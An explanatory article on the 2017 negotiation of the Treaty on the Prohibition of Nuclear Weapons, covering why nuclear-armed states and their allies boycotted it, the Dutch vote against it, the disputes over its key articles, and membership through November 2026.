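A few days before the talks, the American ambassador to the UN, Nikki Haley, said a ban would make the United States and its allies "more vulnerable" and strengthen "bad actors like Iran and North Korea who would not abide by it" (Schneidmiller, in *Trump Administration Affirms Opposition to Nuke Ban Treaty*). On 27 March 2017, as delegates gathered in the General Assembly hall, she stood outside with the British ambassador, Matthew Rycroft, and the French deputy ambassador, Alexis Lamek. Representatives of eighteen other countries joined them, according to a magazine report quoted in Truthdig's *U.N. Envoy Nikki Haley’s Tough Stance on International Relations*.

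UNifeed's *UN / NUCLEAR BAN* (2017), the UN's own video record, includes their statements. Haley asked whether anyone believed that North Korea would agree to a ban. She said that if others disarmed in good faith, North Korea "would be the one cheering". Rycroft said the negotiations "cannot and will not work", and that disarmament had to be gradual, multilateral and "within existing international frameworks". Lamek said that the three countries still relied on deterrence for security and stability, and that a ban would divide the parties to the NPT.

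When the conference adopted the treaty on 7 July, the three governments issued a joint statement saying, "We do not intend to sign, ratify or ever become party to it." They added that their legal obligations would therefore not change (London CND, *UK refuses to ‘sign, ratify or ever become party to’ nuclear ban*, 2017). They also said that the initiative ignored the realities of international security. Joining, they argued, was incompatible with nuclear deterrence, which they credited with keeping the peace in Europe and North Asia for over seventy years (TASS). They did not need the word "ever" to make this argument. All three claimed to want a world without nuclear weapons eventually, and a government that disarmed because conditions had improved would have no obvious reason to refuse the treaty.

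### The case for refusing

Paul Schulte, a former British defence official, set out the British and French case in the European Leadership Network's *Breakthrough or Breakpoint?* (2017), a collection of essays on the ban. Britain and France together held fewer than 4 per cent of the world's warheads and had roughly halved their arsenals since the Cold War. Schulte could find no nuclear-armed state that had changed its plans in response to these cuts. He argued that giving up the remaining weapons would give Russia a nuclear advantage in Europe and make NATO depend even more on the United States, and that nobody expected Russia to reciprocate. A government that thinks its weapons prevent an attack would, by joining the treaty, give up that protection in return for promises from countries that do not threaten it.

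Another objection, partly separate from this one, concerns verification. Schulte complained that the campaign passed over the technical problem of proving that a state has dismantled its warheads. In the same collection, the researchers Raymond Wang and Tong Zhao explain that part of the problem is secrecy. The more certain inspectors want to be that an object is a warhead, the more they must learn about its secret design, and little equipment is ready that can confirm this without revealing the design. This is a good reason not to disarm on trust, but experts from nuclear-armed states are also best placed to solve the problem.

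Christopher Ford, who handled policy on weapons of mass destruction at the US National Security Council, argued in New Paradigms Forum's *Responding to the "Ban"* that the treaty would not eliminate a single weapon but might make the world more dangerous by undermining the legitimacy of extended deterrence in US alliances. Daryl Kimball, the director of the Arms Control Association, objected that Ford had confused nuclear protection with the much larger conventional side of these alliances. Kimball also doubted that allies would build their own bombs if they stopped hosting American ones.

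Schulte also argued that the pressure would fall hardest on the "most scrupulous and democratic" nuclear-armed states. Russia fits this argument well. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat writing in the same collection, could not name one reputable Russian think tank or non-governmental organisation that supported the ban even slightly, and he attributed this more to conviction than to government control. But Schulte reported that the negotiations had made little impression on public opinion in Britain or France, so the pressure was weak even in those two democracies.

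These reasons explain why a state would not join the treaty, but not why it would refuse to attend the negotiations, since it could attend, argue, vote no and never sign. The worry about legitimacy best explains that refusal. According to Schulte, France had boycotted the humanitarian conferences because it did not want to legitimise a polarising process driven by majority votes. Britain and the United States had gone to Vienna in 2014 on what he calls a false promise of a consensus outcome, and Austria had then issued its pledge. If all three had attended the New York negotiations, supporters could have said that the major Western powers had helped to write the ban.

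### Russia, China and the other four

Russia objected as firmly as the Western powers but more quietly. Mikhail Ulyanov, who ran arms control at its foreign ministry, called nuclear weapons "one of the elements that hold together international security" in an interview that September. The foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said in October that the treaty ignored factors affecting strategic stability, including new types of weapons. Sokov traces this attitude to 1999, when NATO bombed Serbia without the Security Council's approval and Moscow concluded that its veto offered limited protection. He suspects that Russia kept its objections quiet to avoid annoying Egypt, Iran and Mexico, which supported the ban and were important to Moscow for other reasons.

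China was the friendliest to the talks of the five nuclear-weapon states. A week before they began, its foreign ministry said that its goal of a complete ban was "fundamentally in line" with their purposes, but China did not attend. Wang and Zhao explain that China could not accept the core prohibitions because it has nuclear weapons and threatens to retaliate with them, even though it promises never to use them first. They also raise the more practical concern that neighbours that joined a ban might try to stop China's missile submarines, which patrol beyond its own waters, from passing.

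India and Pakistan objected mainly to the forum. India wanted a comprehensive convention with international verification, negotiated in the Conference on Disarmament. After the treaty was adopted, India announced that it was not bound by it. Pakistan said a disarmament treaty had to take account of every state's vital security interests and rest on consensus. It was defending the consensus rule it had used to hold up talks on fissile material.

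Israel voted against the mandate and said little more. It neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, and talks about how owners should declare and destroy their arsenals would have made that silence awkward. North Korea had voted for the mandate in October 2016. A year later, in remarks prepared for the First Committee, it said that it supported total elimination but could not join the treaty while the United States rejected it. (Perkovich (2017) treats North Korea as an exception to the boycott, but the European Leadership Network's collection counts all nine states as absent, as UN News did.)

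### Why most allies stayed away too

Chatham House (2021) notes that 28 of NATO's 29 members when the treaty was adopted took no part in the negotiations. Australia and South Korea were also absent. Japan withdrew after its ambassador spoke on the first day. He said that a ban would not eliminate a single warhead and would deepen divisions, including among the non-nuclear states.

The treaty posed a real legal problem for NATO members. Kerry Buck, Canada's ambassador to NATO, later told a parliamentary committee that a state that ratified it could no longer support the alliance's nuclear sharing arrangements, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. In September 2017 the allies said jointly that a ban that included no nuclear-armed state would not be effective and risked "creating divisions and divergences" (NATO). Japan also had three nuclear-armed neighbours: China, Russia and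 North Korea. Hirofumi Tosaki, a Japanese security researcher, says Tokyo could not base its defence on the hope that these governments would eventually accept the norm against nuclear weapons.

American pressure may have strengthened the allies' resolve, but it probably changed few minds. In Norway, the Conservative-led government that took office after the Oslo conference was complaining by 2015 that the push for a ban had undermined the original initiative. In 2016 it voted against the mandate, but said it understood the frustration behind the proposal and blamed the nuclear-weapon states for failing to "engage wholeheartedly". Emil Dall, who wrote the chapter on NATO in the European Leadership Network's collection, says that countries like Norway and the Netherlands are held back both by their obligations and by their belief that deterrence makes them safer.

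### The Dutch exception

The Dutch government joined the negotiations in New York largely because its parliament wanted it to. PAX and its partners had collected more than 45,000 signatures for a citizens' initiative on a national ban, enough to force a parliamentary debate. During that debate, on 28 April 2016, members proposed a motion urging the government to work for international negotiations. Chatham House considers the motion an important reason for the Dutch decision to take part.

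In October 2016 the Dutch government abstained in the UN vote on holding talks about a nuclear weapons ban. Washington wanted it to vote no, while its own parliament had called for a yes (DutchNews.nl's *The Netherlands abstains in UN nuclear weapons vote* (2016)). The foreign minister, Bert Koenders, told parliament that the resolution contained "inaccuracies and erroneous findings" (NL Times' *Netherlands didn't vote on UN talks over international nuclear weapons ban* (2016)). But the official explanation of vote said that the Netherlands had consistently supported a legal prohibition as one element of a world without nuclear weapons (Dutch government's *Stemverklaring van Nederland bij de Verenigde Naties* (2016)).

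On the second day of the talks, the Dutch delegate told a mostly hostile room that a treaty without wide support from nuclear powers would not be viable, and that it had to be consistent with the obligations of NATO members (The Mainichi (2017)). The Netherlands would sign only if the text was compatible with those obligations, contained adequate verification and did not undermine the NPT. Its delegation proposed amendments, and in July it concluded that the draft met none of these conditions. "We have negotiated in good faith and have been open about our intentions," the Dutch government told the conference. The delegation then asked for a vote and was the only one to vote against the treaty.

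The first condition was close to impossible to meet. NATO says it will remain a nuclear alliance for as long as nuclear weapons exist, and a former Dutch prime minister, Ruud Lubbers, said in 2013 that American bombs were stored in the Netherlands. To satisfy the Dutch, the conference would have had to exempt countries that host nuclear weapons or help plan their use, which were the countries campaigners most hoped to influence. When parliament asked again, the Dutch government still concluded in a legal analysis (2019) that several parts of the treaty were incompatible with NATO membership.

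Dall thinks that attending still helped the government by calming the immediate domestic demand to support the ban, since ministers could tell parliament that they had gone and tried.

### The reply that everyone was invited

The General Assembly had encouraged all members to take part, and supporters said the absent states had excluded themselves. On the day of the adoption, the campaign group Article 36 accused Britain of boycotting the talks while claiming to support multilateral disarmament (Article 36's *Majority of states agree to ban nuclear weapons at United Nations* (2017)). The accusation is hard to dismiss because Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty imposes a duty to negotiate, and the "existing international frameworks" that Rycroft preferred were deadlocked.

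The invitation was limited, however, because the mandate had already settled that the conference would write a prohibition. A nuclear-armed state could have argued about the wording, the inspections and the conditions for entry into force, but not for cutting arsenals first and banning the weapons last. Nor does Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty require states to attend every conference that a majority calls. The boycott looks worse, though, because the absent states also failed to offer another negotiation.

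### What the boycott changed

The absence of the nuclear-armed states made the negotiations faster. By Sanders-Zakre's count (2017, in *Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty Adopted*), delegates finished after four weeks of talks, less than seven weeks after the first draft. Speaking for Switzerland, Dallafior (2017), in *Explanation of Vote*, still called the president's task "undoubtedly" difficult. But because no state in the room had its own nuclear arsenal to protect, negotiators could write one set of prohibitions for all parties. They did not need a privileged category like the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states, or an exception for extreme self-defence, the issue that had divided the judges of the International Court of Justice in 1996.

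Other parts of the text suffered because few of those present had ever handled a warhead or negotiated its destruction, though South Africa, which had dismantled its own, was there. Russia even objected when the International Atomic Energy Agency was invited to take part. Russia's ambassador in Vienna said the ban's initiators were watering down the goals of the agency's inspections.

The nuclear-armed states' absence may have mattered more because it prevented bargaining than because it deprived the talks of expertise. Kimball agrees with American officials that the treaty should have required stricter inspections of non-nuclear states. But he finds it unsurprising that most delegations resisted new obligations when accepting them would not have brought firmer disarmament commitments from the nuclear powers. Those powers could have offered such a trade, but they stayed away and then criticised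 a result for which they were partly responsible.

The Dutch experience is the best available evidence on whether the absent states could have softened the text by attending. In 2022 the Dutch government said it had made "concrete suggestions" in 2017 that might have made the treaty acceptable to other NATO members too, and that the conference had rejected them. But a single ally that everyone expected to refuse the treaty had little to offer in return. A large group including the United States could have promised to improve its own disarmament commitments, and moderate participants such as Sweden and Switzerland might have been willing to make a deal.

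Stopping the treaty would have been much harder, because the states that voted against the mandate or abstained in 2016 were too few to block a two-thirds vote unless they won over some of its supporters. Delay was more realistic, since the conference had a fixed closing date and a determined group could have used up the time with amendments. But the same majority in the General Assembly could then have voted for another session.

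By attending, the United States, Britain and France could have secured a somewhat better text, but they still would not have signed it, and their presence would have made the conference look more authoritative. Given their belief in deterrence, staying away was defensible. That choice is harder to defend for allies such as Norway and Germany, which said they shared the goal and worried about a divided world. The Netherlands attended and voted no, and it remained a NATO member in good standing.

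## How was the treaty text negotiated in 2017?

Elayne Whyte Gómez, Costa Rica's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, presided over both sessions of the conference. At the first, in March 2017, delegates had no draft to discuss and spent the week saying what a treaty should contain. Whyte Gómez turned their statements into a first draft, which she circulated on 22 May. From 15 June, delegates went through it article by article. *Negotiation of a Nuclear Weapons Prohibition Treaty* (Ritchie, Borrie and Caughley, 2017) reports that states could suggest wording, but that she kept control of the text because she preferred an exchange of views to a drafting exercise.

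After issuing a second draft on 27 June, Whyte Gómez handled Article 1 herself and had Ireland, Chile and Thailand each run closed consultations on a group of other articles. Small delegations worried that their views would go unheard because the meetings ran in parallel. In *One more week to the nuclear ban*, a campaigners' newsletter, Acheson (2017) thought two days of these talks had produced a much stronger text. Whyte Gómez circulated a third draft on 3 July, leaving four days for translation and for delegations to get instructions from their capitals.

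The second draft, the United Nations' *Draft Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2017), shows some signs of haste. One paragraph on entry into force refers to the fiftieth ratification and the next to the fortieth. Guatemala had proposed requiring 25 ratifications and Sweden 80. Delegates also saved time by not defining a nuclear weapon. Sweden wanted a definition, but Austria thought it unnecessary, and the NPT has operated without one.

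### The prohibitions

Article 1 lists what each member undertakes "never under any circumstances" to do. The bans on making, possessing, transferring and using nuclear weapons were in every draft and caused little disagreement. Delegates argued mainly about what to add to them.

Chile, Ecuador and South Africa wanted to ban threats to use nuclear weapons, to undermine the legitimacy of deterrence. Austria, Sweden and Switzerland pointed out that the UN Charter already forbids threats of armed force, and that a special rule for one weapon might cast doubt on the general one. Caughley and Mukhatzhanova (2017), in *Negotiation of a Nuclear Weapons Prohibition Treaty*, a negotiators' guide to the first draft, doubted that the addition would achieve much. Possessing a weapon is hard to describe as a threat, so a ban on threats might leave much of deterrence untouched, unlike a ban on possession.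 The second draft only recalled the Charter rule in its preamble. By 30 June, after the closed consultations, Article 1 contained an explicit ban on threats, which remained in the final text.

This ban matters for members without nuclear weapons mostly because of Article 1(e), which forbids them to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what the treaty prohibits. A member therefore may not encourage an ally to threaten nuclear retaliation on its behalf.

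Testing raised the same concern about duplicating an existing rule. Ireland and New Zealand wanted the treaty to mention testing to close loopholes. Brazil and South Africa wanted to go beyond the 1996 test-ban treaty and cover newer methods, such as computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction. Austria and Indonesia thought the ban on developing nuclear weapons was enough, and Mexico and Switzerland feared that a second rule would compete with the test-ban treaty. Caughley and Mukhatzhanova cite a warning from Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House adviser on arms control, that states might prefer the new ban because it came without monitoring stations or inspections, and they reply that repeating an obligation does not cancel the earlier one.

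The first two drafts banned test explosions, in wording close to that of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The final text instead adds "test" to the list of forbidden activities. Because this ban does not mention explosions, a member could argue that it also covers simulations, but the treaty does not settle the point.

Indonesia, Ecuador and South Africa supported a ban on transit, the passage of nuclear weapons through a member's waters or airspace. CPNN's *UN nuclear ban treaty negotiations* gives their argument that a state cannot consistently ban nuclear weapons and let nuclear-armed ships through. No government opposed the aim, but ships have rights of passage under the law of the sea, and the nuclear powers generally refuse to say which vessels carry nuclear weapons. Delegates also had the example of the Southeast Asian nuclear-weapon-free zone, whose unclear effect on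 transit is one of the main reasons the five nuclear-weapon states have not joined its protocol. The final treaty does not mention transit. This addressed one of the concerns in a paper the United States had sent its NATO allies in October 2016. The Netherlands was the only one of those allies to take part in the talks.

Some delegations and campaigners wanted the treaty to explicitly ban military preparations, such as planning and training for nuclear strikes, and others wanted it to explicitly ban financing. Opponents replied that the ban on assistance already covered these activities, and Young Australians in International Affairs (2017) reported doubts that anyone could verify or enforce a ban on financing. The negotiators left both out. TRANSCEND Media Service's *We’ve Got a Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapons*, a commentary on the third draft, urged states to put on record that they understood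 the ban on assistance to cover preparations for use.

The cluster munitions convention was a precedent for settling the question of investment later. It does not mention investment, but by 2017 about 40 of its members had said that it prohibits investing in producers or can be read that way, and at least ten had passed laws banning such investment. But each government decides for itself, so a bank may face a ban in one member state and none in another.

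### Membership for a nuclear ally

All the drafts prohibited members from hosting another country's nuclear weapons. Under the final Article 1(g), a member may not allow any "stationing, installation or deployment" of them on its territory. Wolfsthal objected on the specialist blog Arms Control Wonk (2017) that this would put NATO states at a disadvantage, because Russia would not have to move its own short-range weapons or let anyone verify where it stored them. The objection is fair, but it is a reason for NATO to negotiate a mutual withdrawal with Russia before a host country joins, which the treaty does not prevent.

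The treaty does not forbid its members from belonging to an alliance with a nuclear power. Its members include Thailand and the Philippines, which are allies of the United States, and Kazakhstan, which belongs to a Russian-led alliance. They can train and fight alongside their allies with conventional weapons. But none of them hosts nuclear weapons or has a formal role in an ally's nuclear planning, so their cases do not show what would happen to a NATO state that joined the treaty.

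Whether a NATO member could join the treaty depends largely on the words "assist" and "encourage", the subject of Casey-Maslen's article *The Nuclear Weapons Prohibition Treaty* (2018). Gro Nystuen, Kjølv Egeland and Torbjørn Graff Hugo argued in *The TPNW: Setting the Record Straight* (2018) that NATO membership and the ban are legally compatible. NATO's founding treaty of 1949 does not mention nuclear weapons, and the alliance sets out its nuclear policy in strategy documents that are politically important but not legally binding. On this argument, a NATO member could join the ban if it hosted no nuclear weapons, left nuclear planning to others and dissociated itself from statements endorsing their use on its behalf. Some allies already opt out of parts of the policy. Denmark, Norway and Spain do not accept nuclear weapons on their territory in peacetime, and France does not belong to NATO's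 Nuclear Planning Group.

These lawyers and the Dutch government, which reached the opposite conclusion in 2019, disagree more about what NATO membership requires than about the ban. If membership requires only what the 1949 treaty does, an ally can join the ban. But an ally cannot join if it must also endorse each declaration that NATO is a nuclear alliance, because that would encourage others to keep nuclear weapons, which the ban prohibits.

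The lawyers have the better reading of the two treaties, but an ally that followed it would still give up nuclear protection, at least officially, and might lose more. After New Zealand stopped admitting nuclear-armed ships to its ports in the 1980s, the United States suspended its defence obligations to the country, even though their alliance treaty stayed in force. A NATO government could not be sure that the United States would treat it more leniently.

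### The safeguards dispute

Critics of the treaty concentrated on inspections. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the NPT standard since the early 1970s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mainly checks the nuclear material a state has declared. Iraq had such an agreement in the 1980s while it secretly worked on a bomb. In 1997 the agency therefore drew up the Additional Protocol, which gives it more information and access to more places so it can also look for undeclared material. The protocol is voluntary, and Brazil and Egypt, which took part in the 2017 talks, had not accepted it.

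The first draft, the United Nations' *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2017), required only the older safeguards agreement. In the second draft, Whyte Gómez adopted an Irish proposal that each state should keep at least the safeguards it already had. Mukhatzhanova considered a stricter option the fairest, which was to require the Additional Protocol of every member, because former nuclear powers and everyone else would then face the same checks.

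Article 3 of the final treaty combines the first two ideas. A member without nuclear weapons must keep its existing safeguards obligations "at a minimum". If it has no comprehensive safeguards agreement, it must start negotiating one within 180 days and bring it into force within eighteen months. So Ireland, which has an Additional Protocol, must keep it while it is a member, but Brazil would not have to accept one if it ratified.

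A small change in wording left some doubt about this rule. The second draft referred to the safeguards in force when the treaty took effect for the state concerned. The final text refers only to the treaty's entry into force, which could mean 22 January 2021 for every state. On that reading, the ban treaty would not require a state that accepted the Additional Protocol in 2023 to keep it.

In April 2018, American officials attacked Article 3 in an outline of legal risks for governments considering joining. They called the treaty "a step backwards on nonproliferation verification", as quoted in Arms Control Law's *Friend or Foe* (2018). *Friend or Foe* argues in response that the ban on assistance goes further than the NPT, because members may not supply uranium or other nuclear material for the five nuclear-weapon states' bombs. This could matter because Kazakhstan and Namibia, two of the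 largest uranium producers, are members.

The American claim is wrong if the new treaty is compared with the NPT, which neither requires states to accept the Additional Protocol nor stops them from leaving it. The claim is stronger if the treaty is compared with good practice, because well over a hundred states had accepted the protocol by 2017. The negotiators could have made the protocol the legal minimum but did not. They also dropped an annex in the first draft that would have required safeguards on nuclear exports. NPT members remain bound by that treaty's export rule, so the omission would matter mainly if one of them left the NPT.

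Newell Highsmith and Mallory Stewart, two former State Department lawyers, also criticised the treaty as unfair in a 2018 article in the journal *Survival*. Article 4 requires only countries that have had nuclear weapons since the treaty's adoption to accept safeguards strong enough to give credible assurance that they have no undeclared nuclear material or activities. Lawfare's *Revisiting the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* summarises their conclusion that this creates a discriminatory framework that would effectively keep any nuclear-armed state out. Mukhatzhanova had already written in June 2017 that former nuclear powers could hardly be expected to accept higher standards than everyone else forever.

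But there is a reason to treat them differently. Inspectors have more to check in a former nuclear power, which has experienced weapon designers and may have tonnes of plutonium or enriched uranium, some of it poorly recorded. A government willing to destroy its whole arsenal also seems unlikely to refuse at the last moment because Brazil had lighter inspections. The unequal standard is a flaw, but it is probably not what keeps nuclear powers from joining the treaty.

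### Two ways in for a nuclear-armed state

The first draft had detailed provisions only for countries that had already disarmed. These were modelled on the case of South Africa, which announced in March 1993 that it had built and dismantled nuclear weapons. The IAEA had finished checking the country's nuclear material by that September. Many states also wanted to let countries join while they still had nuclear weapons and destroy them afterwards, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. This was difficult because the treaty banned possession and the negotiators could not write a detailed plan for other countries' arsenals. They therefore made an exception to the ban on possession and left most of the details for later.

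Suppose Country A joins with 200 warheads, while Country B destroys its 200 before joining. Unless otherwise noted, the deadlines in the table run from the day the treaty takes effect for each country, which is 90 days after it deposits its ratification.

| Step | Country A: joins, then disarms | Country B: disarms, then joins |
|---|---|---|
| Before the treaty takes effect | Nothing required | Eliminates its weapons programme, including all related facilities or their military use |
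| Immediately | Takes every nuclear weapon out of operational status | No weapons left |
| Within 30 days | Declares to the UN Secretary-General that it has nuclear weapons | Declares that it had them and has eliminated its programme |
| Within 60 days | Submits a binding plan, with dates, for verified and irreversible elimination | No plan required |
| Negotiation and verification | Negotiates the plan with an international authority, which submits it to the members' next meeting for approval; then destroys its weapons under that plan | Cooperates with the authority, which verifies that the elimination is irreversible and reports to the members |
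| IAEA safeguards | Starts negotiations by the day it completes the plan; agreement in force within 18 months of their start | Starts negotiations within 180 days; agreement in force within 18 months |
| Reporting | Reports to each meeting of members, and makes a final declaration once the safeguards agreement is in force | Reports to each meeting until it has met its obligations |

A state that joins while it still has nuclear weapons must destroy them as soon as possible, and no later than a deadline that the treaty left its members to set at their first meeting. In 2022 they set it at ten years, with a possible extension of up to five. A state that hosts another country's nuclear weapons can also join before they are removed, but it must have them removed promptly and then declare that it has done so.

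The treaty assigns most of the difficult work to an authority that it does not identify. Members may designate one body or several, but Lawfare noted that they had not yet done so and that the treaty does not explain how the authority would verify elimination. If a nuclear-armed state joined before members had designated an authority, the UN Secretary-General would have to call an extraordinary meeting. Members would then have to decide which sites the authority could enter, what makes elimination irreversible, and how inspectors could identify a warhead without learning its design. For Country B, inspectors would have to reconstruct the past from records and leftover material, and Mukhatzhanova warns that nuclear-armed states may not know exactly how much material they have produced.

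Under the first draft, the IAEA would have checked Country B, but the final text left the choice of inspector open. This has some advantages, since the agency has no general mandate to count warheads or missiles, and future nuclear members could help design a system they trusted. But a government considering disarmament cannot know in advance what inspections it would face.

Country A also takes the greater military risk. It must stand down its weapons immediately, even if its rivals have not joined, and only then negotiate how to destroy those weapons. A cautious government would prefer to negotiate reductions with its rivals first and join after they had all carried them out, which Mukhatzhanova says the treaty allows. The disarmament agreement would then be negotiated outside the treaty.

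Article 4 applies only to countries that had nuclear weapons after 7 July 2017, the day the treaty was adopted, so it does not apply to South Africa or the former Soviet republics that gave up nuclear weapons in the 1990s. The first draft used 5 December 2001, a deadline from an American-Soviet arms treaty, but a date linked to the new treaty was simpler.

### Victims and contaminated land

Articles 6 and 7 deal with people harmed by the use or testing of nuclear weapons, and with contaminated land. Delegates broadly supported helping victims but disagreed about how to do it without making countries pay for damage that others had caused. The first draft required a state to assist its victims only if it was "in a position to do so". It gave states a right to ask for help with contaminated land but no duty to clean it up.

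The final Article 6 is stricter. Each member must provide medical care, rehabilitation and psychological support to affected people under its jurisdiction, and take "necessary and appropriate measures" to clean up its land. Under Article 7, other members that are able to must help with money, equipment or expertise. A member that has used or tested nuclear weapons has a responsibility to assist the members it affected.

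This last provision does not bind the countries that carried out the tests as long as they stay outside the treaty. Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union tested its bombs, and Kiribati, where Britain and the United States did, therefore took on duties towards their own people that the testing states have not accepted. Though it looks unfair, this approach comes from the cluster munitions convention, which starts from a government's obligations to its citizens rather than from blame. Article 6 also expressly preserves any duties that other states have under international law, so Kazakhstan and Kiribati did not give up claims against them by joining. The members have worked to implement these two articles since 2021.

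### Withdrawal and other treaties

The last major argument was about withdrawal from the treaty. Whyte Gómez had copied most of the withdrawal clause from the NPT and other arms treaties, including the three months' notice and the requirement that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised the state's supreme interests. On 5 July, Palestine and South Africa led an attempt to delete the clause. Acheson (2017), in *And the text goes to translation*, shared their view that no national interest could justify returning to weapons the treaty rejected on humanitarian grounds.

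Most of the states that spoke agreed, and Whyte Gómez moved to remove the withdrawal clause, to applause. Algeria, Bangladesh, Egypt, Iran, the Philippines and Sweden were among those that resisted. The clause's opponents then gave way to avoid endangering the treaty's adoption two days later. Even without the clause, a state could have withdrawn under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties if it showed that the parties meant to allow it.

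Under the final Article 17, a state must give twelve months' notice before leaving the treaty. If it is a party to an armed conflict when the year ends, it stays bound until it no longer is. Earlier drafts had limited this conflict rule to wars between states and occupations. The final wording seems to cover civil wars too, so a government fighting a long insurgency might be unable to leave for years. But a state can still decide for itself whether its supreme interests are in danger, and the withdrawal clause will be most tempting to a government that has begun to want nuclear weapons. The longer notice gives other countries time to respond. Supporters of the clause also argued that a government may be readier to join if it knows it can leave.

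The relation to other treaties was delicate because the Netherlands, Sweden and others insisted on compatibility with the NPT. The first draft stated that the new treaty did not affect its members' "rights and obligations" under the NPT. Some feared the word "rights" would support the nuclear-weapon states' claim that the NPT lets them keep their arsenals, but deleting it alone could have endangered the right to peaceful nuclear energy. The negotiators removed "rights" from the article and affirmed the right to nuclear energy in the preamble. A preamble creates no obligations of its own, but Rietiker and Mohr (2018), in *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, explain that it helps in interpreting the articles.

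Under the final Article 18, which dropped the second draft's mention of future agreements, the treaty does not prejudice members' obligations under existing agreements "where those obligations are consistent with the Treaty". According to Lawfare, legal experts have taken this condition to mean that the NPT is subordinate to the ban. The wording gives some support to this reading, because Article 18 does not protect an obligation that conflicts with the ban. But it is hard to find such an obligation in the NPT, which does not require anyone to have nuclear weapons, host them or help an ally use them. The ban also cannot change the rights of NPT parties that stay outside it. The condition would matter more to a NATO member if its alliance commitments actually required it to support nuclear weapons.

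### The vote

Whyte Gómez hoped to adopt the treaty by consensus on 7 July, the last day of negotiations. The Netherlands requested a vote instead, and the treaty was adopted 122 to 1, with Singapore abstaining. Singapore was the only member of the Southeast Asian nuclear-weapon-free zone that did not support the treaty.

The treaty was adopted by the UN conference that negotiated it, and the official version, the United Nations' *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2017), is a conference document. The General Assembly had only convened the conference, though some accounts, including *The nuclear weapons ban treaty and the non-proliferation regime* (2018), say that the Assembly adopted the treaty. Because the vote took place at the conference, the states that boycotted it were not recorded as voting against or abstaining. Palestine and the Holy See, which have no vote in the Assembly,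 took part in the conference as states and voted for the treaty.

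## Who has joined, and what do the parties do?

The treaty opened for signature in New York on 20 September 2017, and fifty states signed it that day. A state that signs becomes a party only when it ratifies, while a state that never signed can join in a single step by acceding. Guyana, Thailand and the Holy See signed and ratified on the first day.

### From signature to entry into force

UN treaty records show how quickly the others followed.

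| Year | New parties | Total at year's end |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3 | 3 |
| 2018 | 16 | 19 |
| 2019 | 15 | 34 |
| 2020 | 17 | 51 |
| 2021 | 8 | 59 |
| 2022 | 9 | 68 |
| 2023 | 1 | 69 |
| 2024 | 4 | 73 |
| 2025 | 1 | 74 |
| 2026 (to the end of November) | 1 | 75 |

Some governments chose symbolic dates. Ireland, Nigeria and Niue joined on 6 August 2020, the 75th anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and Saint Kitts and Nevis joined three days later, on the anniversary of the bombing of Nagasaki.

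By mid-October 2020 the treaty had 47 parties and needed three more to enter into force. The United States then wrote to governments that had joined, saying "you have made a strategic error" and urging them to withdraw their ratifications. The Associated Press, which obtained the letter, reported that Washington also called the treaty dangerous to the NPT. The timing made legal sense because a state can generally take back its ratification before a treaty enters into force. After that, it would have to use the treaty's slower withdrawal procedure.

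No government withdrew. Jamaica and Nauru ratified on 23 October 2020 and Honduras became the fiftieth party the next day, so the treaty entered into force ninety days later, on 22 January 2021.

Only seven states joined in the four years after 2022, fewer than in 2021 alone. American pressure may have discouraged some governments, but there are more ordinary explanations. The most willing states had already joined, and campaigners could no longer use the target of fifty ratifications to hurry the rest. The landmine treaty, by comparison, had more than a hundred parties within three years of opening for signature.

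### Where the members are

At the end of November 2026 the treaty had 75 parties and 26 further signatories. Tonga was the latest to join, in July, and Gabon the latest to sign, in September. allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026) reports that Khalilur Rahman, president of the UN General Assembly, described the two groups together as a majority of the world's countries. They are, but the parties alone are only 38 per cent of the 197 states that could join.

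| Region | Parties | Signed only | Some of those that have done neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 26 | 5 | Argentina, Suriname |
| Africa | 18 | 16 | Egypt, Kenya, Morocco |
| Asia and the Middle East | 14 | 4 | Japan, South Korea, Iran, Saudi Arabia |
| Pacific | 12 | 0 | Australia, Papua New Guinea, Marshall Islands |
| Europe and North America | 5 | 1 | All NATO members, Switzerland |

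More than sixty of the 75 parties are in regions covered by nuclear-weapon-free zones, whose members had the least to give up by joining. Every member of the South Pacific zone has joined the ban except Australia and Papua New Guinea. The five European parties are Austria, Ireland, Malta, San Marino and the Holy See.

None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined (Arete News, *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks*, 2026), and neither has any NATO member, Japan, South Korea or Australia. Kazakhstan, which is a party, and Kyrgyzstan, which signed in September 2025, come closest to being exceptions because they are allies of Russia, but both are also in the Central Asian nuclear-weapon-free zone.

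Membership is also low in the Middle East, where only Palestine has joined, although most of the region's governments supported the treaty in 2017. Egypt, Iran and Saudi Arabia all voted for it but have not signed. Egypt has long refused new arms control commitments while Israel stays outside the NPT, which probably explains why it has not signed.

### States that considered joining and did not

Sweden voted for the treaty but has not signed it. In 2017 the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* reported that the US defence secretary, Jim Mattis, had warned his Swedish counterpart that signing could harm military cooperation. Sweden was not yet in NATO, but it trained with the alliance and expected its help in a war. The government asked a diplomat, Lars-Erik Lundin, to study the consequences of joining the treaty, and in January 2019 he advised against it. That July the foreign minister, Margot Wallström,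 announced that Sweden would not sign for the time being. She said the treaty did not define clearly which weapons it covered and left its relationship with the NPT uncertain. Sweden joined NATO in March 2024, which makes it very unlikely to join the treaty in the foreseeable future.

In Switzerland, which also voted for the treaty, the government and parliament disagreed about joining. A group of officials concluded in June 2018 that the country should stay out for now, partly because it might want to cooperate with nuclear-armed states or their alliances if it were attacked. The government accepted this advice in August, but by the end of the year both chambers of parliament had told it to sign and ratify. The government reviewed the question and decided again in March 2024 not to join. That July, campaigners began collecting signatures for a popular vote on requiring the government to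 join.

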